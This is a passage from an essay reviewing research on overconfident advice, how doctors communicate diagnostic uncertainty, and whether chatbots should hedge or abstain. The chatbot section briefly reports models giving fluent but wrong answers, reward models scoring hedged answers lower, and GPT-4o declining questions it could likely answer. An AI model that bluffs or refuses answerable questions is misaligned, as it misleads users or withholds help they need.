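A patient who seeks a second opinion is making a rough check of whether anyone could have made the diagnosis from the information available. If the second doctor can't name the cause either, the first doctor's "I don't know" looks more reasonable. The check fails if the second doctor bluffs. An employer is usually in a better position than a patient to make this check, but one who asks only whether the diagnosis was right will reward lucky guesses.

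The model depends on strong experts recognizing when a question has no answer. If good doctors often mistake an unanswerable question for one they should be able to answer, checking whether it was answerable will do less to encourage honesty.

### When confidence wins customers

The model's listeners infer competence from an answer, and real people seem to infer it from confidence as well. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable they seemed to the students.

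*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) found that competition makes advisers more overconfident. In its experiments, advisers paired with a single customer were overconfident, and this helped them sell their advice. Those who had to compete with other sellers were even more overconfident.

In 2009, New Scientist described an experiment by Moore in an article reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each one was, but not each one's guess. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only take or leave one person's advice. In later rounds buyers tended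 to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect.

The buyers' preference had some basis. Moore pointed out that precision and expertise tend to go together, since people give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. But confidence stops being a useful clue once advisers learn that they can fake it.

### When errors come to light

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how people respond to advisers whose confidence does not match their accuracy. They too had people judge weights from photographs. Each participant made an estimate, received advice from a fictional adviser and could then revise the estimate. Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure on average, and modest ones about 30%. For the first five photographs, half of the advisers were always right and the other half always wrong.

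In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. Confident advisers scored higher than modest ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67) but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84), evidently because participants penalized misplaced confidence.

Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved toward the advice:

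persuasiveness = |final estimate − first estimate| / |adviser's estimate − first estimate|.

The score is the fraction of the gap between a person's first guess and the advice that the person closes after hearing it. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 scores 0.7. In the first study, people averaged 0.84 with accurate advisers and 0.54 with inaccurate ones, while the advisers' confidence made no clear difference.

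A second study varied whether its 377 participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some learned this after every photograph, some never did, and some could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they were earning toward a $100 prize.

| Information about accuracy | Persuasiveness of confident advisers | Persuasiveness of modest advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
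| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without information about accuracy, people followed the confident advisers almost completely, even though half of those advisers were wrong every time.

When the information was for sale, 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with a modest adviser. Confident advisers were therefore less likely to face the checks that would have exposed them. Among participants who never bought the information, confident advisers scored 0.83 and modest ones 0.42. Among those who did buy it, the scores were nearly equal, although people who chose to buy may have differed in other ways.

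Patients often cannot tell whether a diagnosis was right. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reports that most symptoms people bring to primary care go away within three months, and that a third may never be explained. A patient who recovers after a confident but wrong diagnosis may therefore credit the doctor with getting it right. Chatbot users can usually check an answer, but checking takes time and seems less necessary when the answer is fluent.

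Disagreement between advisers can expose an error, and it can also make the advisers seem less credible. In one experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), participants judged information about whether a medicine worked. When the information came from doctors, participants rated the sources' credibility at an average of 62 out of 100 if the information was ambiguous and 51 if it conflicted. A doctor who bluffs therefore risks losing credibility if the patient is likely to see someone else.

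### Stating the uncertainty without sounding unsure

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes earlier work in which Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. For example, an adviser can say without hesitation that a baseball team has a 57% chance of winning. People rated advisers who lacked confidence less favorably, but they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice.

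Ratings might not reflect what people do, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) next tested whether people follow advice that states its uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who mostly predicted sports results and could earn money for accuracy. Each participant made a prediction and then saw an adviser's. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others saw the same guess and a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

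In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more likely to follow advice that included a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes the adviser more believable because people know the future is uncertain. A range also lets people see when their own guess is far off.

Most of these studies presented the advice as coming from a statistical model, so their findings may apply more to software than to doctors. A range with a best guess is still an informative answer, so the results support hedging more than abstaining, and numerical hedges more than vague ones.

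Audiences also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain and advisers had less reason to be only moderately confident.

### How patients react to "I'm not sure"

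A patient with a worrying symptom has more at stake than someone betting on a football score. Dahm and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of uncertainty in primary care and found mixed reactions among patients.

Several studies suggest that patients trust doctors less when they bluntly admit uncertainty. In a 2018 experiment, Bhise and colleagues asked 71 parents to react to a doctor's explanation of abdominal pain that had lasted three weeks. Parents trusted a doctor who openly said "not sure" less than one who implied uncertainty with words such as "most likely" or listed the possible diseases. They also thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice. In a 2002 British survey of 66 general practitioners and 550 patients, patients had less confidence in doctors who said "I don't know", and they took such statements worse than the doctors expected. They didn't mind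 a doctor looking something up or saying "let's see what happens", and some saw it as a good sign.

Other studies found little or no harm from expressing uncertainty. A 2007 American study recorded 100 doctors with actors posing as patients and surveyed 4,746 real patients. Doctors who openly expressed uncertainty did not get lower ratings for trust or knowledge. A Dutch study of 82 consultations found no link between words like "maybe" and patients' anxiety.

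The doctor's sex may also matter. Swiss researchers found that male patients were less satisfied when a female doctor expressed uncertainty, but not when a male doctor did. Female patients did not show this difference. Any such penalty would not depend on whether the doctor's uncertainty was justified.

The result most favorable to admitting uncertainty comes from a study of 43 consultations at an American veterans' clinic. Patients were more satisfied when doctors openly expressed uncertainty, but only if the doctors also spoke positively, gave information and treated the patient as a partner. In observational studies like this one, doctors who admit uncertainty may differ in other ways that patients like. Doctors probably also admit uncertainty more often to patients with harder problems, which could make honesty look worse than it is.

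Cox, Hatfield and colleagues avoided these problems with a randomized experiment in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (2025). They showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed uncertainty in several ways in one video and acknowledged none in the other. The rest of the consultation was the same, and participants saw the videos in random order.

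About 64% of participants preferred the doctor who admitted more uncertainty (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%). The video of that doctor also made people more worried, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust was 0.17 points higher, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.65. The true effect on trust could be a small loss or a modest gain, but a large loss seems unlikely.

The participants were watching someone else's consultation, and 77% of them had been to university. They could also compare the two doctors, whereas a real patient who sees only the uncertain one may wonder whether another doctor would know. Even so, more than a third preferred the doctor who acknowledged no uncertainty. Neither education nor measured tolerance of uncertainty predicted this preference, so a doctor would find it hard to guess which patients share it.

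Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should lean toward telling patients more. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, a 2025 ethics paper, argues that the benefits of telling a patient something can sometimes justify harmful worry. Worry can also serve a purpose, and some doctors share their doubts so that patients will return if they get worse. The video experiment didn't clearly confirm that this works, since people's stated likelihood of returning rose by only 0.31 points, which could be chance.

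### What doctors expect

Doctors disagree about whether admitting uncertainty builds or damages trust. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, an earlier study by Cox's group, some doctors said that openness builds trust because it shows patients how their doctor is thinking. Others feared that patients would doubt their competence. One saw no point in mentioning that a scan might have missed something, because it would "just send them home with worry".

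These expectations seem to affect what doctors do. *Physicians' attitudes about communicating and managing scientific uncertainty* (Portnoy, Han and colleagues, 2011) surveyed American doctors about treatments with uncertain benefits and harms. About a third of the 1,500 doctors surveyed were in general practice, and the response rate was 48%, according to *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, 2017). Doctors who thought that more of their patients would react badly to ambiguity shared less of it. They were also more likely to decide for the patient what was best, and to withhold a treatment because the evidence for it was uncertain.

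The survey can't show whether doctors hide uncertainty because their patients have reacted badly before, or expect bad reactions because they find uncertainty uncomfortable themselves. Either way, the expectation is hard to correct, because doctors who never admit uncertainty don't find out how patients would react. The video experiment suggests that such doctors are right to expect patients to worry but probably overestimate the loss of trust.

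A doctor who hides uncertainty can also lose a patient's trust if the patient notices. *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?* reports on focus groups with patients, carers and professionals. One patient described her anger at staff who would not "come clean and say they're uncertain". She and her husband had been discussing end-of-life care because nobody would tell them how bad things were. For a carer in another group, feeling that professionals knew what they were doing mattered more than whether they were right.

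### The case for a confident doctor

Some of the best evidence in favour of sounding confident comes from a 1987 trial by K. B. Thomas, a British general practitioner, titled *General Practice Consultations: Is There Any Point in Being Positive?* Thomas took 200 patients who had symptoms but no abnormal signs, and whom he could not definitely diagnose, and randomly assigned them to a positive or a negative consultation, with or without treatment. In the positive consultations, he gave patients a firm diagnosis and said they would be better in a few days. In the negative ones, he said he could not be certain what was the matter.

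Two weeks later, 64% of patients who had the positive consultation said they had got better, compared with 39% of the others. Patients were also more satisfied after the positive consultation. The treatment, a placebo, made almost no difference, with 53% of treated and 50% of untreated patients reporting recovery.

This is a serious argument for sounding sure, because a confident manner may do more good than a prescription for patients whose illness will probably pass, and an accurate "I don't know" may leave them feeling ill for longer. If the benefit is real, it has to be weighed against the value of honesty.

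The positive consultation combined a diagnosis with a prognosis, and Thomas had grounds only for the prognosis. He didn't know what the patients had, but he had good reason to expect that most would recover. A doctor could say, "I can't tell you exactly what's causing this, but I've found no sign of anything serious, and it usually clears up within days." The trial didn't test this mix of admitted uncertainty and reassurance, so it can't show whether the false diagnosis contributed anything. It also relied on patients' own reports of the outcome, which a cheerful doctor might influence without changing the illness.

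Worried patients need to know what happens next, and a doctor can often tell them even without a diagnosis. The plan might include what to watch for, when to come back and which test to do first. As in the meningitis example, the doctor can be definite about the plan while admitting that the cause is uncertain.

Patients sometimes find it reassuring when a doctor admits to not knowing. In *Experiences of being diagnosed with unruptured intracranial aneurysm*, a 2026 interview study of people with a bulge in a brain artery, one participant recalled being reassured by a doctor who said that many people are born with the condition and that there was no reason to worry because "we simply do not know whether anything is wrong". Others began to doubt their doctors after vague explanations or poor follow-up, so patients seem to react to how clear an explanation is as well as how certain it is.

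Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, accepts that honesty about weak medical evidence often leads to distrust. He recommends careful hedging and realistic expectations, but thinks they work only when the doctor has a compassionate relationship with the patient.

One such wording presents uncertainty as normal and expected. In an experiment on messages about COVID-19, Han et al. (2021) found that mentioning scientific uncertainty made people more worried and made infection seem more likely. Adding that such uncertainty was normal brought both measures back to their levels with a message that didn't mention uncertainty. Appeals to hope or to helping others did not. But in an earlier experiment about a vaccine-preventable disease, reported in *Communication of Scientific Uncertainty*, Han, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered people's intention to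 get vaccinated, and that calling it normal made no difference. Wording that calms people may not change their decisions.

### How users react to hedged chatbot answers

Chatbots can't draw on a long relationship with the patient, so the wording of the answer matters more. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its responses began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

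Less personal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This is awkward for chatbot designers because the wording that most reduces misplaced trust is close to the wording that patients disliked most in a doctor.

It also shows how users' ratings can mislead a developer. People made fewer mistakes with the hedged system but had less confidence in it. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users how much confidence they had in each would therefore pick the one that led to more mistakes. The reward models also give hedged answers lower scores, which further favors the unhedged version.

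In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound more or less certain depending on the model's internal confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement is more important, because a chatbot that attached the same warning to every answer could lower people's confidence to the right average level without helping them decide which answers to check.

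Both experiments used older models and paid participants, who had to use the system the researchers gave them. Neither can show whether a user with a choice of chatbots would come back to the one that hedges.

### Would users leave a chatbot that abstains?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it often said "I don't know". Live Science also published the article, as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepted that the open rubrics OpenAI's researchers had just proposed would reduce hallucinations, but he estimated that ChatGPT might then say "I don't know" to 30% of questions.

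Xing also drew on his experience with an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with displays that showed confident readings, even if those readings later proved inaccurate. He also argued that a model that works out how sure it is needs more computation than one that just answers, and that a company with a huge number of free users has to pay for it. Tangermann, in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, summarized the position as lose-lose for the industry.

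Moore's experiments somewhat support this argument. Advisers exaggerated most when customers could go to a rival, as every chatbot company's customers can. Even if all the companies would prefer a more honest market, the first whose chatbot abstained more often might lose customers to the others.

The 30% figure is much weaker, because Xing based it on how uncertain the facts in training data are, and people also ask chatbots to edit letters, explain ideas and write code. A model can abstain on most obscure trivia and still answer nearly everything an ordinary user asks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its many abstentions on SimpleQA. The correctness threshold can also vary, so a chatbot could guess freely at a film title and be more cautious about a drug dose.

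The argument about cost depends on how a model decides when to decline. Comparing two answers to every question would be expensive for a free service, but a model trained with a three-way reward can decline without any extra calls to the model. Xing made an exception for uses such as medical diagnosis, where mistakes are serious enough to justify the computation.

Users might also change their minds if they could see the errors. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, confident advisers lost their advantage when people learned for free how accurate the advisers had been. Published error rates could similarly reduce the advantage of confident chatbots, at least among hospitals and other employers that compare products before buying. An individual user who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a rare disease will often never find out, and so has no reason to switch.

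Some of the users who left would have good reason to. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined many questions it would probably have got right. Someone who can easily check an answer loses a useful lead each time that happens, and would be better off with a tentative answer.

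## How medical training and institutions press for an answer

Doctors learn how to handle their own ignorance before they have patients who could reward or punish them for admitting it. The senior colleagues who teach them on the wards also grade them. Once they qualify, they work with hospitals, insurers and courts that often want a diagnosis. Much of the writing on this goes back to Renée Fox, a sociologist who watched medical students in the 1950s, and Jay Katz, a psychoanalyst who asked in 1984 why doctors hide their doubts from patients.

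### Fox's students at Cornell

From 1953 to 1958, Fox observed students at Cornell University Medical College through their four years of training, and in 1957 she published her essay "Training for Uncertainty". In *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* (1980), she looks back on that work and describes three sources of uncertainty: students had not mastered all existing medical knowledge, that knowledge was incomplete, and students found it hard to tell their own ignorance from the gaps in the field. When students couldn't explain a patient's symptoms, one of them said, it might be "your fault" or "the fault of the field".

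The difficulty of telling a question nobody could answer from a gap in one's own knowledge probably matters most for its effect on bluffing. Students who can't tell the difference are in the position of the weak experts in Backus and Little's model. For all they know, saying "I don't know" will expose a gap that a better student wouldn't have.

Fox saw the students become more candid about uncertainty and better at reasoning in probabilities. With patients, they also learned to feel and show enough "certitude" to make decisions and give reassurance. They often joked about uncertainty, which she took as a sign that it still troubled them. On a research ward she had studied earlier, the doctors bet on diagnoses and on whether a patient would live.

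The Hastings Center's *Omicron, the Legacy of Renée Fox, and the Uncertain Practice of Medicine*, an essay by the physician Joseph Fins, quotes one of Fox's third-year students. The student was sure that senior doctors admit their ignorance, but felt that at this stage "you have to believe in the rule rather than the exception." That is a reasonable way to learn, since someone who doesn't yet know how pneumonia usually looks can't do much with the exceptions. The danger is that students will keep the confident manner after they have learned enough to consider the exceptions.

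Fox's evidence comes from close observation of one American school, and her retrospective gives no count of how often students bluffed. After fieldwork in Zaire, she came to think her early analysis was culture-bound, because she had not considered that some societies might have no concept of chance or probability.

### Katz on doctors' silence

Katz, who taught law at Yale, wrote about qualified doctors and their patients in two 1984 works, the book *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* and the article *Why Doctors Don't Disclose Uncertainty*. The book draws on history, court decisions and case studies. Katz used "silence" to mean that doctors talked to patients about many things but did not invite them to share in decisions. Taffs, Kerridge and Lipworth (2023), in *The silent world of assisted reproduction*, reproduce one of his examples, an ancient Greek text that advises doctors to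 work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient".

Katz thought this silence once had a justification. Johnson explains in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*, a review of the reissue of Katz's book, that early doctors had few effective treatments, so a confident manner may have been much of the cure. Modern doctors have more to offer and more to tell, but the profession kept the habit of silence. Katz's explanation is partly Freudian: doctors come to see themselves as all-knowing parents and fear that patients will find out they are not. Johnson thinks Katz relies on such concepts more than he needs to. Teachers can pass a habit on to students without any unconscious motive.

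In *Introduction to "The Silent World of Doctor and Patient"*, Capron (1987) reports that he and his colleagues asked third-year medical students in Los Angeles how they would introduce themselves to patients. Many said they would use the title "Doctor" because patients would let only a doctor examine them. Capron wondered how they knew this. Like doctors who mislead patients about a diagnosis, the students who would misstate their status relied on an untested belief about what patients can accept.

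Capron also describes the objections to Katz. Thomas Duffy, a professor of medicine at Yale, argued that illness makes people vulnerable, and that a trustworthy doctor serves them better than an insistence on autonomy. He also thought that medicine usually has enough scientific certainty to make Katz's constant disclosure of doubt unnecessary. The ethicist Arthur Caplan pointed out that many patients are reluctant to take part in medical decisions. In K. B. Thomas's trial, patients recovered better after positive consultations, which gives Duffy some support. But Thomas had no diagnosis to give those patients, so medicine's general certainty did not help them, and this was the kind of case that concerned Katz.

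### Questions on the ward round

On a ward round, a team of doctors and students reviews its patients one by one. A junior member reports the night's events and the morning's test results, and a senior doctor (the attending physician in the United States) asks questions. The junior has to answer at once, in front of colleagues, and the person asking may decide their grade.

*Case and Commentary* (2007), a teaching case in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes a student named Leah who wants a high grade because she plans a career in internal medicine. Her work is so good that busy junior doctors sometimes don't see her patients before the day begins. One morning, with a gruff and rigid attending, she is dishonest about laboratory results she doesn't have. Her reputation makes this more dangerous, because colleagues who trust her reports have stopped checking them.

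In 1998, Green, Farber and colleagues sent short scenarios to all 330 internal medicine residents at four teaching hospitals, asking whether they would deceive colleagues (*Lying to each other*, 2000). Of the 67% who replied, 14% said they were likely to invent a laboratory value when reporting to an attending, 36% said they would use deception to avoid swapping an on-call shift, and 5% said they would lie about having checked a patient's stool for blood to cover up a mistake.

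The 14% is about 30 residents, and it measures what they expected to do, which may differ from what they did. Residents may have been reluctant to admit they would lie, even in a confidential survey, and those most willing to lie may not have replied. Small changes to some scenarios changed how many residents said they would deceive, so the situation seems to matter as well as the resident's character. Looking up a result is probably quicker now than in 1998, which should make inventing one less tempting.

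A resident who invents a laboratory value is hiding missing information about the case that they could usually get within minutes. The bluff often succeeds. Suppose nine in ten patients on a ward have a normal potassium level, and a resident who forgot to check reports a normal one. The report will usually be close to the truth, and the attending will have no reason to doubt it. The tenth patient, however, has a dangerous level that nobody treats. The resident risks little, as on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, but the patient can be seriously harmed.

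Some trainees exaggerate without planning to deceive anyone. *On Bullsh\*t and Medical Education*, a commentary by a medical teacher, describes trainees who report far more experience than their peers and then can't perform at that level. The teacher's colleagues disagreed about whether this was lying. The commentary suggests that these trainees mainly want to improve their self-image and care little whether their claims are accurate. If so, warning them against lying may not help much, because they don't think of themselves as liars.

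### Shame and masked doubt

In *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students* (2023), Harendza, Bacher and colleagues trace the reluctance to admit doubt to training that values correct knowledge and good grades above everything else. Students feel ashamed of uncertainty because others often take it for incompetence. Harendza and colleagues cite research by Lingard and colleagues on case presentations, the formal summaries students give their seniors, as evidence that students tend to hide their uncertainty.

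Their own study looked at handovers, in which one doctor passes patients to the next at the end of a shift. In a simulated first day of residency, 87 final-year German students each saw three actors playing patients, then handed the cases to a fellow student. One patient had a raised creatinine level because a hantavirus infection had caused her kidneys to fail. The researchers found 6,358 pieces of clinical reasoning in the transcripts. They marked words that weakened a claim, such as "maybe" and "probably", or strengthened it, such as "definitely" and "of course".

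Overall, students weakened claims more often than they strengthened them. They hedged mostly when discussing what should follow from the findings, and were more likely to strengthen plain statements of fact. This is sensible because a urine result is usually more certain than the best next step. The study therefore doesn't show that students hide all their doubts, at least from one another. It also can't show whether the hedges matched how unsure the students were, because it examined only wording and left out open statements such as "I am uncertain". A doctor taking over at night may easily miss a "maybe", so Harendza and colleagues want students to learn to state their uncertainty openly.

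Some doctors think that patients should not see any uncertainty. Sallay, Martos and colleagues (2022), in *Medical educators' experiences on medically unexplained symptoms and intercultural communication*, ran focus groups with 13 doctors and psychologists connected with a Hungarian medical faculty. One physician said that uncertainty "shouldn't be revealed" and aimed instead to show "a calm, determined action". One comment doesn't show how common this view is, but it is notable because the participants were chosen partly because they teach.

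The groups also agreed that telling patients with unexplained symptoms that there is no problem insults most of them. A doctor who won't say "there is nothing wrong" and doesn't want to say "I don't know" has few other options, and the easiest is to order another test.

Trainees feel the same pressure. The 22 German general practice trainees interviewed for *Facing uncertainty in primary care* wanted to talk to patients about uncertainty but feared that it would make them look incompetent. In *Uncertainty in medicine*, Hatch (2017) argues that doctors themselves encourage the public to believe they offer certainty, by presenting diagnoses and research with "triumphant finality". If Hatch is right, patients demand certainty partly because of how doctors have behaved.

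### Billing codes, records and referral forms

American clinics can bill insurers for outpatient care without naming a disease. Every visit needs at least one code from a list called ICD-10-CM, but the code can be for a symptom or an abnormal test result. Under a long-standing rule, coders must not record a disease that the doctor has described as "probable", "suspected" or "questionable". They must code only what the doctor is sure of. If a patient has a cough and the doctor suspects pneumonia, for example, the coder records the cough.

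If a doctor still describes an inpatient's illness as "probable pneumonia" at discharge, the hospital codes it as pneumonia, as though someone had confirmed it. A clinic would code only a symptom for the same uncertain diagnosis. Neither code records how likely the doctor thought pneumonia was, so hospital billing data make diagnoses look more certain than the doctors said they were.

The outpatient rule allows a doctor to leave the diagnosis open. Doctors may still have a reason to name a disease, for example if an insurer will pay for a scan only with certain diagnoses. This motive is plausible, but we can't infer from that how often doctors act on it.

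Patients' access to their medical records can also discourage doctors from writing down their doubts. In *The voice of the self*, a study based only on interviews with general practitioners, some doctors said they thought twice before recording a hypothesis once patients could read their own notes. If a doctor leaves out "possible lymphoma" to avoid frightening the patient, the next doctor won't learn of the suspicion either.

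Referral forms often ask for a suspected diagnosis, which could push doctors to commit to one, but there is little evidence that this happens. Forms can also make it easier for doctors to tell specialists that they are unsure. England's guideline on urgent referral for suspected cancer generally sets the threshold at about a 3% chance of cancer, so a GP can defer to a specialist about a patient who probably doesn't have cancer without claiming otherwise. The threshold is low because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

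### Short visits and commercial pressure

Explaining an uncertain diagnosis takes time, and doctors often have little of it. Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, studied more than eight million American primary care visits. More than half of the patients with upper respiratory infections received an inappropriate antibiotic prescription, and each extra minute was associated with a 0.11 percentage point lower chance of receiving one. Ten extra minutes would therefore reduce the rate by only about one point. This is evidence that visit length has a small effect on prescribing, though the visits may have differed in other ways.

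Johnson's review criticizes Katz for paying little attention to pressures like these, which make long conversations less likely. Katz did suggest that talking might save money if it helped patients avoid unnecessary tests and treatments. But savings for a health system as a whole might not help a doctor with a full waiting room.

Clinics may also have a commercial reason to sound hopeful. Taffs and colleagues interviewed 31 professionals and 25 patients about fertility treatment in Australia. One doctor said the key was to keep patients "on the treadmill" if they were likely to succeed after several cycles. Another said patients who want a certain treatment will find a doctor who provides it, even if their current doctor would rather discuss the evidence. None of the professionals openly admitted to misleading patients, so the interviews show a motive but don't establish how much it affects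 what patients hear. The doctor who wanted patients to continue may also have been right that continuing gave them the best chance of a baby.

### Fear of lawsuits

Doctors may be sued for missing a disease but seldom for ordering an unnecessary test. In the earlier threshold example, where treatment did nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, testing was worthwhile if the probability of disease was between about 2% and 47%. If a doctor who fears being sued counts a missed case twice as heavily, the benefit of treating a sick patient rises from 9 to 18, and the doctor should start testing at about 1% and treat without testing above about 31%. Fear of a lawsuit therefore leads doctors to test more patients who are probably well and to treat more who might be ill without testing them first.

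Some evidence suggests that liability affects care. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals at a time when active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent care there but their family members could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

This evidence concerns how much care doctors give, not whether they also overstate their certainty. In *Malpractice Prevention Through The Sharing Of Uncertainty*, Gutheil, Bursztajn and Brodsky (1984) argue that openness about uncertainty protects doctors better against lawsuits. Anxious patients look to doctors for certainty, and if both respond to uncertainty defensively, it drives them apart. A patient who knew about the doubt from the start should have less reason to feel deceived by a bad outcome. The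 argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether openness reduces lawsuits.

### When a test or a prescription stands in for an answer

A doctor who doesn't know what is wrong can order a test, and often should. The test gives the doctor something definite to do and postpones saying "I don't know". In *Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty*, Kassirer (1989), who had helped develop the testing thresholds used above, blamed discomfort with uncertainty for the overuse of tests. Under the threshold rule, doctors should often stop testing while some uncertainty remains, but one of the German trainees said that university hospitals sometimes give the impression that doctors keep testing until none is left.

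Alam and colleagues cite research showing that doctors who tolerate uncertainty poorly incur higher costs for tests and treatment. A German survey in their review also found that GPs less tolerant of uncertainty investigated more. These are correlations, and doctors with more complicated patients may have good reasons both to feel uncertain and to order more tests.

In obstetrics, the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden observed doctors taking aggressive steps against the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it was. Capron, summarizing her account, notes that this can be a legitimate response to uncertainty. But doctors usually didn't tell women that they were uncertain or that they had chosen this strategy. Patients who don't know why a doctor wants a test may guess wrong. According to *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, researchers in British hospitals found that patients sometimes imagined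 frightening diagnoses when doctors didn't explain their tests.

Doctors can use a vague diagnosis, like a test, to deal with uncertainty. *The conceptualization of acute bronchitis in general practice* reports that GPs used the label "acute bronchitis" when they were unsure whether a patient had a cold or pneumonia. Antibiotics are indicated for pneumonia but not for a cold. The label sounds like a third disease, but it may mean "somewhere between these two". The paper suggests that better training in uncertainty might help GPs decide against antibiotics with more confidence.

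A Dutch trial by Cals, Butler and colleagues (2009) supports this idea. It included 431 patients with chest infections at 20 general practices. Some GPs were given a quick blood test to use on patients. It measures C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps show whether an infection is serious. Some were trained to ask patients about their worries and expectations and to explain how such illnesses usually develop. Others received both the test and the training, or neither.

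| Comparison | Patients given antibiotics with it | Patients given antibiotics without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 31% | 53% |
| Communication training | 27% | 54% |

GPs who had both help reducing their uncertainty and training in talking with patients prescribed antibiotics to 23% of patients. Either one alone also cut prescribing substantially, as we would expect if doctors had been giving some prescriptions in place of an answer. Patients recovered about equally well in every group, so many of the extra prescriptions had probably done little good. But the training also dealt with what patients expected, so we can't tell how much of the change came from doctors being more comfortable with their doubts.

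The effect was smaller in a larger study. Little, Stuart and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of internet-based training on antibiotic prescribing rates for acute respiratory-tract infections*, tested online versions of both kinds of training with 4,264 patients in six European countries. GPs who had the communication training prescribed antibiotics to 36% of patients, compared with 45% for GPs who did not.

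### Official ways to leave a question open

Some parts of medicine have made uncertainty a standard result. American radiologists report mammograms in numbered categories, and category 3, "probably benign", means the chance of cancer is no more than 2%. The usual next step is another scan after six months. The radiologist has hedged, but the patient's doctor knows how large the doubt is and what to do next.

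Pathologists who examine cells from a lump in the thyroid gland can report "atypia of undetermined significance", meaning that the cells look abnormal but it is unclear whether they are cancerous. The doctor may then take another sample or order a genetic test. Pathologists could also use this category to avoid committing themselves. To discourage this, the reporting system includes a recommended limit of about 10% of results, although the right share depends on how difficult a laboratory's samples are.

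General practitioners can record "abdominal pain" without naming a cause, send the patient to a colleague for a second opinion, or arrange to see the patient again. One German trainee suggested telling patients that there was no sign of acute danger, so doctor and patient could leave the question open and watch how things developed. Telling the patient what should bring them back sooner is part of what doctors call safety-netting. Doctors who do this are using time as a kind of test, which works well for illnesses that change slowly but is a bad way to handle those that can kill overnight.

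Alam and colleagues describe a British study of how health professionals discussed screening and hormone treatment with patients. Some emphasized what was certain for now, such as the result of today's scan. Telling a patient that today's scan is clear is accurate, but it can mislead a patient who takes it as a promise about next year. Others gave a coherent account of risks and benefits that blurred the uncertainty in the evidence. Still others openly acknowledged the uncertainty and agreed on a provisional decision with the patient.

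The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, now tells them to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis, in guidance quoted by Cox and colleagues. Practice still varies. Martha Gerrity, an American physician who developed a scale for measuring how doctors react to uncertainty, said in I.M. Matters' *How to handle uncertainty* (2023) that doctors had become less inclined to conceal their uncertainty over the previous 10 to 20 years. She linked this to changes in medical education, including forms of assessment that rely less on a single right answer. This was her impression, and she did not cite a measured trend.

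### Teaching doctors to communicate uncertainty

Most of the British doctors interviewed for *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* had received no formal teaching on how to tell patients that a diagnosis is uncertain. They had learned by watching senior doctors and through trial and error. Several said that medical school had emphasized certainty, and one recalled learning how to deliver a diagnosis but not what to say without one. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* describes a medical culture that urges students to find one diagnosis that explains everything. It contrasts this with Hickam's dictum, an old medical joke that patients can have as many diseases as they please.

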